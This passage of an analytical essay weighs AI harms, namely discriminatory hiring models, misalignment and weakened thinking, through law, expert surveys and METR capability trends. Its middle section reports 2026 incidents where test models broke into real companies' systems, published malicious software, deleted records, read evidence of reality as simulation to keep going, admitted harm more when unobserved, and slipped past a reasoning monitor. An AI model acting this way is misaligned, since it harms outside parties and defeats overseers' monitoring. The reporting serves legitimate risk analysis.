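The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and most gave Black men lower scores. If an employer hired everyone above a fixed score, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

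A small difference can add up over a job search. Suppose one applicant has a 10 percent chance of an interview each time he applies, and another has an 8 percent chance because of a biased score. After 20 applications, the first has an 88 percent chance of at least one interview and the second has 81 percent. This assumes that employers decide independently. If they all use the same model, the second applicant may be rejected everywhere for the same reason. With a mix of prejudiced and fair recruiters, he would still have a chance with the fair ones.

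Human recruiters discriminate too, as researchers have shown for decades by sending employers matching résumés under different names. The harm AI adds is the difference between its bias and the bias of the people it replaces. A model with a 2-point bias would reduce discrimination at a firm whose recruiters had a 5-point bias, but introduce it at a firm whose recruiters had none. The experiment cannot show which case is more common. The models it tested are also old by late-2026 standards, and companies may give a model different instructions or combine its score with other information.

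Employers' own audits can miss discrimination too. Sellers describes Stanford University research in which a hiring tool could pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for an office job, and the same numbers apply for a warehouse job. The tool passes 20 Black and 30 white applicants for the office job, and 30 Black and 20 white applicants for the warehouse job. An audit of the totals finds nothing wrong, because 50 people from each group passed, even though the tool steers Black applicants away from the office job.

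### How well the law covers these harms

A capacity-first writer can object that discrimination is an old problem with laws, regulators and lawyers already devoted to it. Mobley can sue over a biased hiring tool, but a student whose reasoning has weakened through years of chatbot use has no obvious legal claim. If weakened reasoning is the more neglected harm, an extra dollar spent on it may achieve more, even if discrimination is just as serious.

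The objection is right about the written law, but less so about its enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using the disparate-impact theory. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley's case, and it has since deleted its guidance on AI. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, the federal government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that enforcing the theory contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

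This matters more for software than for human managers, because a model doesn't leave evidence of intent as a manager might in a prejudiced email. The court threw out Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination. His disparate-impact claim continues because private citizens can still bring such claims, but they have to find lawyers and obtain data that a federal agency could have demanded.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by blaming AI. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits, and the city can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In December 2025, however, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the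 comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. A low number of recorded violations may therefore reflect limited checking by the regulator.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions. Regulators have also used data protection law against discrimination. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. The fine only moved money from one part of the state to another, and the budget for the victims is more than 4,000 times the fine.

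The EU's AI Act adds stricter rules for software used in hiring, credit and public benefits, including human oversight and checks for bias in data. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned using personal profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A program like Pasco County's might fall outside that ban, because its list drew on arrest records and human analysts made part of the judgment.

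Weak enforcement strengthens the case for spending more to fight discrimination, because the laws, courts and legal concepts already exist and much of what is missing is inspectors and access to records. An agency that could inspect employers' applicant data might learn within months what Mobley's lawyers have not been able to establish in almost four years. No comparable institution protects people's ability to think, so extra money there would first have to go toward working out what to measure and who should be responsible.

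## Model tests and incidents that bear on misalignment

Since 2026, models from at least four companies have broken into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Until then, people had some reason to discuss misaligned AI as a purely future danger, as they often do. The known damage from the break-ins is small compared with that of the Dutch benefits affair, so they matter mostly as evidence of what more capable models might do.

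### Four break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the escape from a test environment that led to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own security tests. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth case, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

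All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the exercises' setup, which an outside partner had built, gave them access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with released versions.

| Model | What it did |
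|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. |
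| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort the exercise. |

The library's operators removed the malicious software within an hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check whether it is dangerous.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, mainly because of experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labeled only 1 percent that way during the incident.

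The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the software, and changed what it saw. When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of runs. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it saw, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

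An honest mistake about what was real therefore can't explain everything the model did. Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task despite the possible harm. In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other AI agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise, which is an important difference from scenarios in which a scheming AI plans a takeover.

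Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers to follow-up questions, but in 27 percent when the researchers told it that nobody supervising the test would read the answer. This is a reason not to assume that models will always be open about what they have done, although Anthropic does not consider the effect large and the model was not concealing a crime. The research model's decision to stop was not very reassuring either, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

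### Other companies and newer models

Unlike the company whose tests were wrongly configured, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic assessed this case separately, so its finding of no concealment in the other four cases does not cover it.

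Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google followed in September, and The Indian Express reported that its model had entered three companies' systems in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). By the end of that month, a US Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on "Rogue AI". Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. He treated the incidents as part of an industry-wide pattern in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

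Newer models seem to behave better. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the successors took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so their rate may not predict their behavior on the real internet.

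Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behavior reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statement that everything was simulated. People make much the same mistake when they adopt a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle.

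### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No incident so far has come close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a catastrophe was unlikely because the company's models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and behave better in them, or their abilities may jump suddenly as the models get larger.

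METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training that makes models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

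The incidents support that doubt. The risk report's case rests partly on Anthropic's assessments of its models' alignment, but the company says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access and dealt with the danger that AI speeds up the building of its own successors. It again found the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July to be low, but METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

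METR's reassurance about misalignment rests mostly on the limited abilities of current models rather than on the strength of the safeguards against them, so how long it lasts depends on how quickly models improve.

### Time horizons and a doubling calculation

METR's best-known measure of that improvement is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the AI takes, and AI is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that can be written as

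chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's average chance of success on such tasks is one half, but the chance can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

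The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues,

horizon after m months = 27 hours × 2^(m/3.6)

After twelve months, the exponent is 3.33 and the horizon is about 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The trend implies that the horizon slightly more than doubled between 15 July, the date of the models in METR's November review, and 20 November.

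Nobody knows what time horizon would make a misaligned model capable of a catastrophe, or whether such a threshold exists. The table uses two invented thresholds, a month of skilled work (about 167 hours) and a year (about 2,000 hours). It shows when public models would reach each one if the current trend held, and if progress were half as fast.

| Invented threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
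|---|---|---|
| One month of work | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year of work | October 2028 | August 2030 |

Errors in today's figure would have a limited effect on the dates in the middle column. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in measuring how long people take could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift each date by only about four months. In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The start and end figures alone suggest slightly slower growth, from one hour to 27 in twenty months, or a doubling about every 4.2 months, but METR measured the 27 hours on different tasks.

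A larger problem is that each doubling may not represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The dates in the table are too late if difficulty levels off again among tasks that take people months, and too early if it rises steeply there.

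METR's tasks also leave out much of what a takeover would require. Most are well-defined technical work, but a rogue system would also have to judge which plans were promising and how people would react. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

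A model that succeeds at each step half the time would also struggle with longer plans, completing a five-step plan only about 3 percent of the time. But if it could make fifty independent attempts without anyone noticing, it would have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The risk implied by a given time horizon therefore depends on the quality of monitoring. The calculation holds safeguards fixed, and METR's reassurance would last longer if safeguards improved as quickly as the models did.

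### Fears about unreleased models

Those dates are for public models, and the laboratories have stronger ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, says that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models far more capable than anything on sale and hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say that training should stop. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can…* (Faisal, 2026) lists two less drastic options under discussion: using future models only inside the company, and selling narrower products with limited outside access.

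OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from using it to build a weapon, but it does not remove the danger of misalignment, because the model may still work on the company's own code and on training its successor, where a reckless shortcut could do the most harm.

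Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The September warnings came from named people, and these accounts add descriptions of problems with specific systems. They don't include test results that outsiders could check.

### AI as a normal technology

Some security professionals read the same incidents much more calmly. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face incident more a story about containment than about an attacker. His later *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure and argues that security practices three decades old still decide the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet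 as intended.

Others doubt that the models acted on their own. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's break-ins would have happened without prompting, and an analyst at the firm jokes that Anthropic was boasting of a higher score than its rival. People did tell these models to hack something, but nobody told Mythos 5 to attack the public. The experiments in which it continued despite signs that the target was real are hard to dismiss as marketing.

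The most developed version of the sceptics' case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had also studied election deepfakes. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, because organizations take a long time to redesign their work around a new tool, especially where mistakes can kill. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

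Narayanan and Kapoor answer the misalignment-first view by distinguishing capability from power. They argue that a model can cause a catastrophe only if it has access to money, machines or people, and that companies normally withhold such access until a system has proved reliable in less important work. They consider trying to guarantee that a model always has the right goals a brittle defence. They prefer the methods engineers use for other unreliable components, such as limited permissions, monitoring and backup systems, together with a society resilient enough to absorb failures. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, risks such as entrenched discrimination, inequality and the erosion of democracy matter far more than catastrophic misalignment.

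They have since narrowed the disagreement. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people and may escape their control. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if, within about a decade, companies built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can. The dispute is therefore partly about timing. In November 2026, Newsroom America quoted Kapoor welcoming METR's more open-ended tests and saying he was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

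The events of 2026 support the essay's advice better than its ranking of risks. Better isolation and blocking would have prevented the four incidents at modest cost, as one would expect of a normal technology. But the models obtained access that nobody had granted them, although it was limited and brief.

The claim that organizations adopt AI slowly is also weakest for AI companies themselves. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI with prescriptions, but an AI company can give a new model access to its own code the same week. Newsroom America describes a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A sceptic can reasonably reply that faster research still faces the same obstacles in the outside world, and that a company can limit its own agents. But both replies rely on companies being careful, and competition makes that harder.

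### The chance of a disaster that has never happened

The incidents do not show how often models misbehave, let alone how likely a disaster is. The three that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of about 141,000 in which a model might have reached the internet, or roughly one in 23,500. In the British tests the figure was nine in 43, or about one in five. The two figures count different behavior under different conditions, and most of the 141,000 runs may never have given the model a chance to misbehave. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often an AI agent handling a company's invoices would misbehave.

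The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. Suppose the annual risk were constant and models had been capable enough to cause a catastrophe for two years. Two years without one would rule out only an annual risk above about 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ten years without one would still be compatible with an annual risk of 25 percent. In reality the risk changes from year to year, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

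Engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened, such as the failure of a new type of reactor, by multiplying the chances of the steps that would lead to one. For misalignment, the steps might look like this:

chance of disaster = chance that a model tries something very harmful × chance that it is able to × chance that safeguards fail × chance that people cannot recover

The chance of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Tests of recklessness give some evidence about the first step, time horizons about the second and tests of monitoring about the third, but all of them measure current models in artificial conditions. A model capable enough to cause a disaster would probably also be better than today's models at getting past its monitors, which would raise the chance of the third step. No test exists for the last step. Someone who puts each of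 the four chances at 50 percent gets an overall chance of about 6 percent, while someone who puts each at 5 percent gets about 1 in 160,000, and no incident so far could prove either of them wrong.

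## How experts and the public rank the harms

Nobody can yet measure the chance that a misaligned AI causes a disaster, or how decades of chatbot use affect a population's thinking, so researchers have asked specialists to estimate how bad these harms could be. The answers are opinions, but unlike exam records or court cases, surveys let researchers ask the same people about many harms.

### The study of 272 experts

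In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 types of AI risk. The types come from an existing list that classifies about 1,700 documented risks.

Discrimination and misalignment each have an entry on that list, but the concerns of capacity-first writers are spread across several. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines overreliance as trusting or depending on AI too much, and loss of human agency as handing key decisions to AI, which may leave people "cognitively enfeebled". Worries about democracy appear under disinformation campaigns, the loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts), the centralization of power and failures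 of governance.

Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. The team invited 826 people who were in its database or recommended by colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. Others applied through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried about AI than those who ignore it. Nearly four-fifths of the experts were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

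The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes extra precautions, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

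The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The figure for false information with mitigations comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
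| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can do things like design weapons or deceive people, whoever or whatever causes the harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. The average severities differ by only 0.05, so the order within the top five means little.

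The five do not include misalignment, discrimination, overreliance or loss of agency. Supporters of either view could still cite this table, because misaligned systems are one way dangerous capabilities could do harm, and the centralization of power is close to what capacity-first writers fear for democracy.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because one catastrophe would probably make others more likely and the experts never estimated the combined chance. "Catastrophe" here also includes harms much less severe than extinction. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost a year's work,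 the $100 billion in lost pay would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

The mitigation figures can't show how much good an extra dollar would do. The chance of catastrophe falls by more than half for competitive dynamics and by less for dangerous capabilities, but that doesn't necessarily mean competitive dynamics are more tractable. A risk that starts high has more room to fall. The experts also received no description of the precautions or their cost, so they may have imagined different policies.

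### Top concerns and severity

The study also asked every expert to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Their choices produced a different order, with weapons and cyberattacks first (chosen by 26.8 percent) and power centralization second (23.5 percent). The next table shows where the harms in this dispute ranked.

| Harm | Among top concerns | By average severity |
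|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and influence | 3rd (22.1%) | Outside the top five |
| Loss of consensus reality | Joint 4th (21.6%) | Outside the top five |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five (about 18%) | Outside the top five |
| Overreliance | 8th | 20th |
| Loss of human agency | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| Discrimination | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |

The 18 percent figure for misalignment comes from a PPC Land article that wrongly names fraud as the experts' leading concern, so the figure may be unreliable.

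Concerns about democracy ranked high in this list, and they might have come first if the study had grouped its entries differently. Disinformation and the loss of consensus reality are separate entries, although both involve the public being unable to find out what is true. Between 22 and 44 percent of experts chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities also overlap, and between 22 and 40 percent chose at least one of those, so merging that pair could also have put it first.

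Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for why overreliance ranked 8th among experts' top concerns but 20th in severity. First, all the experts chose top concerns from the whole list, but they rated severity only for risks in their own fields. Overreliance may be easy for outsiders to notice, since anyone can watch a colleague paste a chatbot's answer into a report. Second, experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

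The first explanation implies that specialists have looked closely at overreliance and found it less serious than other people assume, while the second implies that the low rating reflects the scale more than the harm. The study's public data could help decide between them. About 111 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in overreliance. If those specialists often named it as a top concern but still rated its severity low, the scale would be the more likely cause. If mostly others named it, the first explanation would gain support.

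Rating severity by field also means that different groups judged different risks. About 125 experts claimed expertise in misalignment, 100 in discrimination and 34 in environmental harm. If a pessimistic group rated one risk at 3.4 and an optimistic group rated another at 3.2, the order might be reversed if the groups swapped risks. The list of top concerns avoids this problem because the same people compared all the risks, but it shows only what concerns them, not how likely or how large they think the harm is.

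### The severity scale

The scale defines each level of harm in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. It has no area for people's ability to think. Part of it looks like this:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
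| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

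According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the study's data online, experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm. They could therefore count lost thinking ability only through its effects on something else. For example, if 10 million young workers each earned $2,000 less a year for five years because they had never learned to reason well, the loss would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic. But an expert would have to think of that calculation without any prompt from the scale.

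The five-year limit makes such effects even harder to count. A 14-year-old who stopped doing her own homework in 2025 will be 19 in 2030, and most of what she might lose in earnings or as a voter would come later. Harms from misalignment are also harder to count if the most capable systems arrive after 2030, though the internet takeover Amodei fears would fall well within the five years.

The severity levels are also inconsistent between areas of harm. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values a life at $100,000. US government agencies use roughly $13 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which would make a million deaths equal to $13 trillion. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic much more easily through financial losses than through deaths. One expert judged that AI scams had already passed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year ($100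 billion spread over five years), while other experts may have imagined a single enormous event.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how hard it is to rate discrimination on this scale. As institutionalized discrimination in one country, it might count as substantial, the same level as a single death. But the budget of almost €12 billion for putting things right falls in a gap in the scale, between the top of the severe range at $10 billion and the bottom of the catastrophic range at $100 billion. An expert who thought about unfair treatment could place the affair at level 3, and one who thought about money could place it at level 4 or higher.

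For the capacity-first view, the most important comparison is between democracy and deaths. The scale puts global democratic collapse on the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a tyranny that nobody can remove, might be closer to 100 million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI weapons have a 20 percent chance of killing a million people, and AI disinformation has a 10 percent chance of bringing about a worldwide tyranny. If the tyranny counts as a million deaths, the weapons are the greater risk, but if it counts as 100 million, the disinformation is 50 times worse.

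| Value of a worldwide tyranny | Expected harm from weapons | Expected harm from disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to 1 million deaths | 200,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
| Equal to 2 million deaths | 200,000 deaths | 200,000 deaths |
| Equal to 100 million deaths | 200,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |

Weapons rank first only if people think a worldwide tyranny is less than twice as bad as a million deaths. At the higher value mentioned in the study, disinformation ranks first by a factor of 50. Evidence about AI cannot show which value is right. A similar correction would also raise the score for misalignment, because the scale puts a million deaths and human extinction in the same top level.

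Averaging the levels also distorts the comparison. Suppose one risk is certain to kill between 1 and 99 people, which is level 3. Another has an even chance of doing almost nothing (level 1) or killing more than a million people (level 5). Both have an average severity of 3, although the second has an expected toll of at least 500,000 deaths. Averaging counts every step up the scale equally, even though each step in the financial column multiplies the loss by about 100.

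This may be why misalignment ranks below false information. Experts estimated that mitigations would lower its chance of catastrophe by 8 points to 9 percent, so their estimate without mitigations must have been about 17 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for false information. Sorting by the chance of catastrophe would put misalignment above false information. Readers can sort the risks either way in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results. Expected harm depends heavily on the worst outcomes, so the chance of catastrophe is a better, though still rough, guide to it than the average level.

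### What the experts wrote

Experts also explained their ratings in writing. Saeri and colleagues published a few comments on each risk, chosen to represent the wider set, so the comments show how some experts reasoned but not how many agreed.

The comments on overreliance fit the idea that the scale missed something. One expert, explaining a severity rating, mentioned lawyers who had submitted AI-written briefs containing invented material, and estimated that one such case could easily cost $10,000. Another, explaining why overreliance was a top concern, described "a gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment" that would develop silently and be very hard to reverse once institutions had been built around it. Both were describing the same risk, but the first was looking for a harm the scale could count.

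Another expert, echoing the experiments on cognitive surrender, wrote that because AI systems are nearly accurate, people gradually lose their suspicion and end up trusting them with everything, although the systems can still make very large errors. A different expert thought the companies deploying AI would bear the responsibility, since they have reasons to ignore methods that reduce overreliance. Across most risks, the panel judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and AI developers and governments the most responsible. That is a reason not to rely mainly on advising students to use chatbots more wisely.

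Some experts took the loss of human agency to mean gradual disempowerment. One gave it a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and 5 percent with mitigations, because low-cost precautions would do little about such slow changes. Another chose it as a top concern because it would probably be neglected and because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within five years, which would make action urgent even if most of the damage comes later.

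A third expert based their severity rating on suicides linked to people using AI as a companion or therapist. Those deaths are a different harm from a voter's inability to follow an argument. An average rating for "loss of human agency" combines these judgments, so it does not show how worried the panel was about harm to people's thinking.

Experts on the panel disagreed about whether misalignment was a real risk. Some argued that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects the human values in its training. Another replied that an AI agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task has acted against its user's wishes, however one describes its motives. The break-ins of 2026, which happened after the panel had finished its work, support that reply.

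One of the more worried experts predicted that by 2030 the best models could reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and called this forecast conservative. If the trend that METR reported a year later continues, the time horizon of public models will pass 40 hours in January 2027 and 80 hours in May. However, the time horizon only requires models to succeed half the time, which is a lower bar than the expert's "reliably". Even so, experts who expected slower progress might now rate misalignment higher. They might also rate overreliance higher, since people have more reason to depend on a system that can do a week's work.

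### Forecasting tournaments

Knowing a lot about AI does not make someone good at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts had no established record as forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people who have predicted many past events unusually well.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the typical expert on AI risk put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, while the typical superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. Participants discussed their reasons for months and could win prizes for persuasive arguments, but the two groups' estimates remained far apart.

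They also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2030. The experts put it at 0.35 percent and the superforecasters at 0.01 percent. In the newer study, the 272 experts gave catastrophe from dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance, more than 60 times the earlier experts' figure. Much of that gap must come from the definitions, since the newer study would count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, while the earlier question required about 800 million deaths. The difference therefore does not show that experts' concern has grown by the same factor.

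The superforecasters' past success is a reason to take their lower estimates seriously, but their record on AI is less impressive. In the tournament, they expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error weakens any estimate of extinction risk that was low mainly because capable AI seemed far away. It does not prove the estimate wrong, because extinction also depends on what people do to prevent it.

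Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with online forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. Their example is a question on the platform Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A factor of ten is too wide to decide which risk should come first. By that standard, 2 percent and 20 percent are consistent, but in the worked example, raising the chance of disaster from 1 to 10 percent was enough to put disaster first at almost any discount rate.

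Tournaments also favour harms with outcomes that are easy to measure. Organizers can score a forecast about deaths because deaths can be counted. They cannot easily score a forecast that citizens will think less well unless they first agree on a test, such as how many 17-year-olds in 2032 will be able to find the error in an official letter without help. Forecasters would then have to take a position on the capacity-first view's central prediction, and a later survey could show who was right.

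### Expectations about thinking and creativity

For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), Elon University surveyed about 300 technology experts on how AI would affect 12 human capacities and behaviors over the following decade. They expected mostly negative effects on nine, including people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex ideas, their confidence in their own abilities and their sense of agency. They were more hopeful about the other three: curiosity and learning, decision-making and problem-solving, and creativity.

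This survey covered effects on thinking, which the severity scale leaves out, and its horizon was ten years instead of five. The result supports the claim that many experts expect some damage. But the university did not sample experts at random or ask them to compare this damage with discrimination or misalignment. An expert could expect people to think less deeply in 2035 and still consider that the least serious of AI's harms.

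The experts could consistently expect less deep thinking but better decisions and problem-solving if they imagined people using AI. A patient might choose a better treatment with a chatbot's help while understanding less about why it is better. The survey did not separate performance with AI from performance without it, and experiments with chatbots show that one can improve while the other gets worse.

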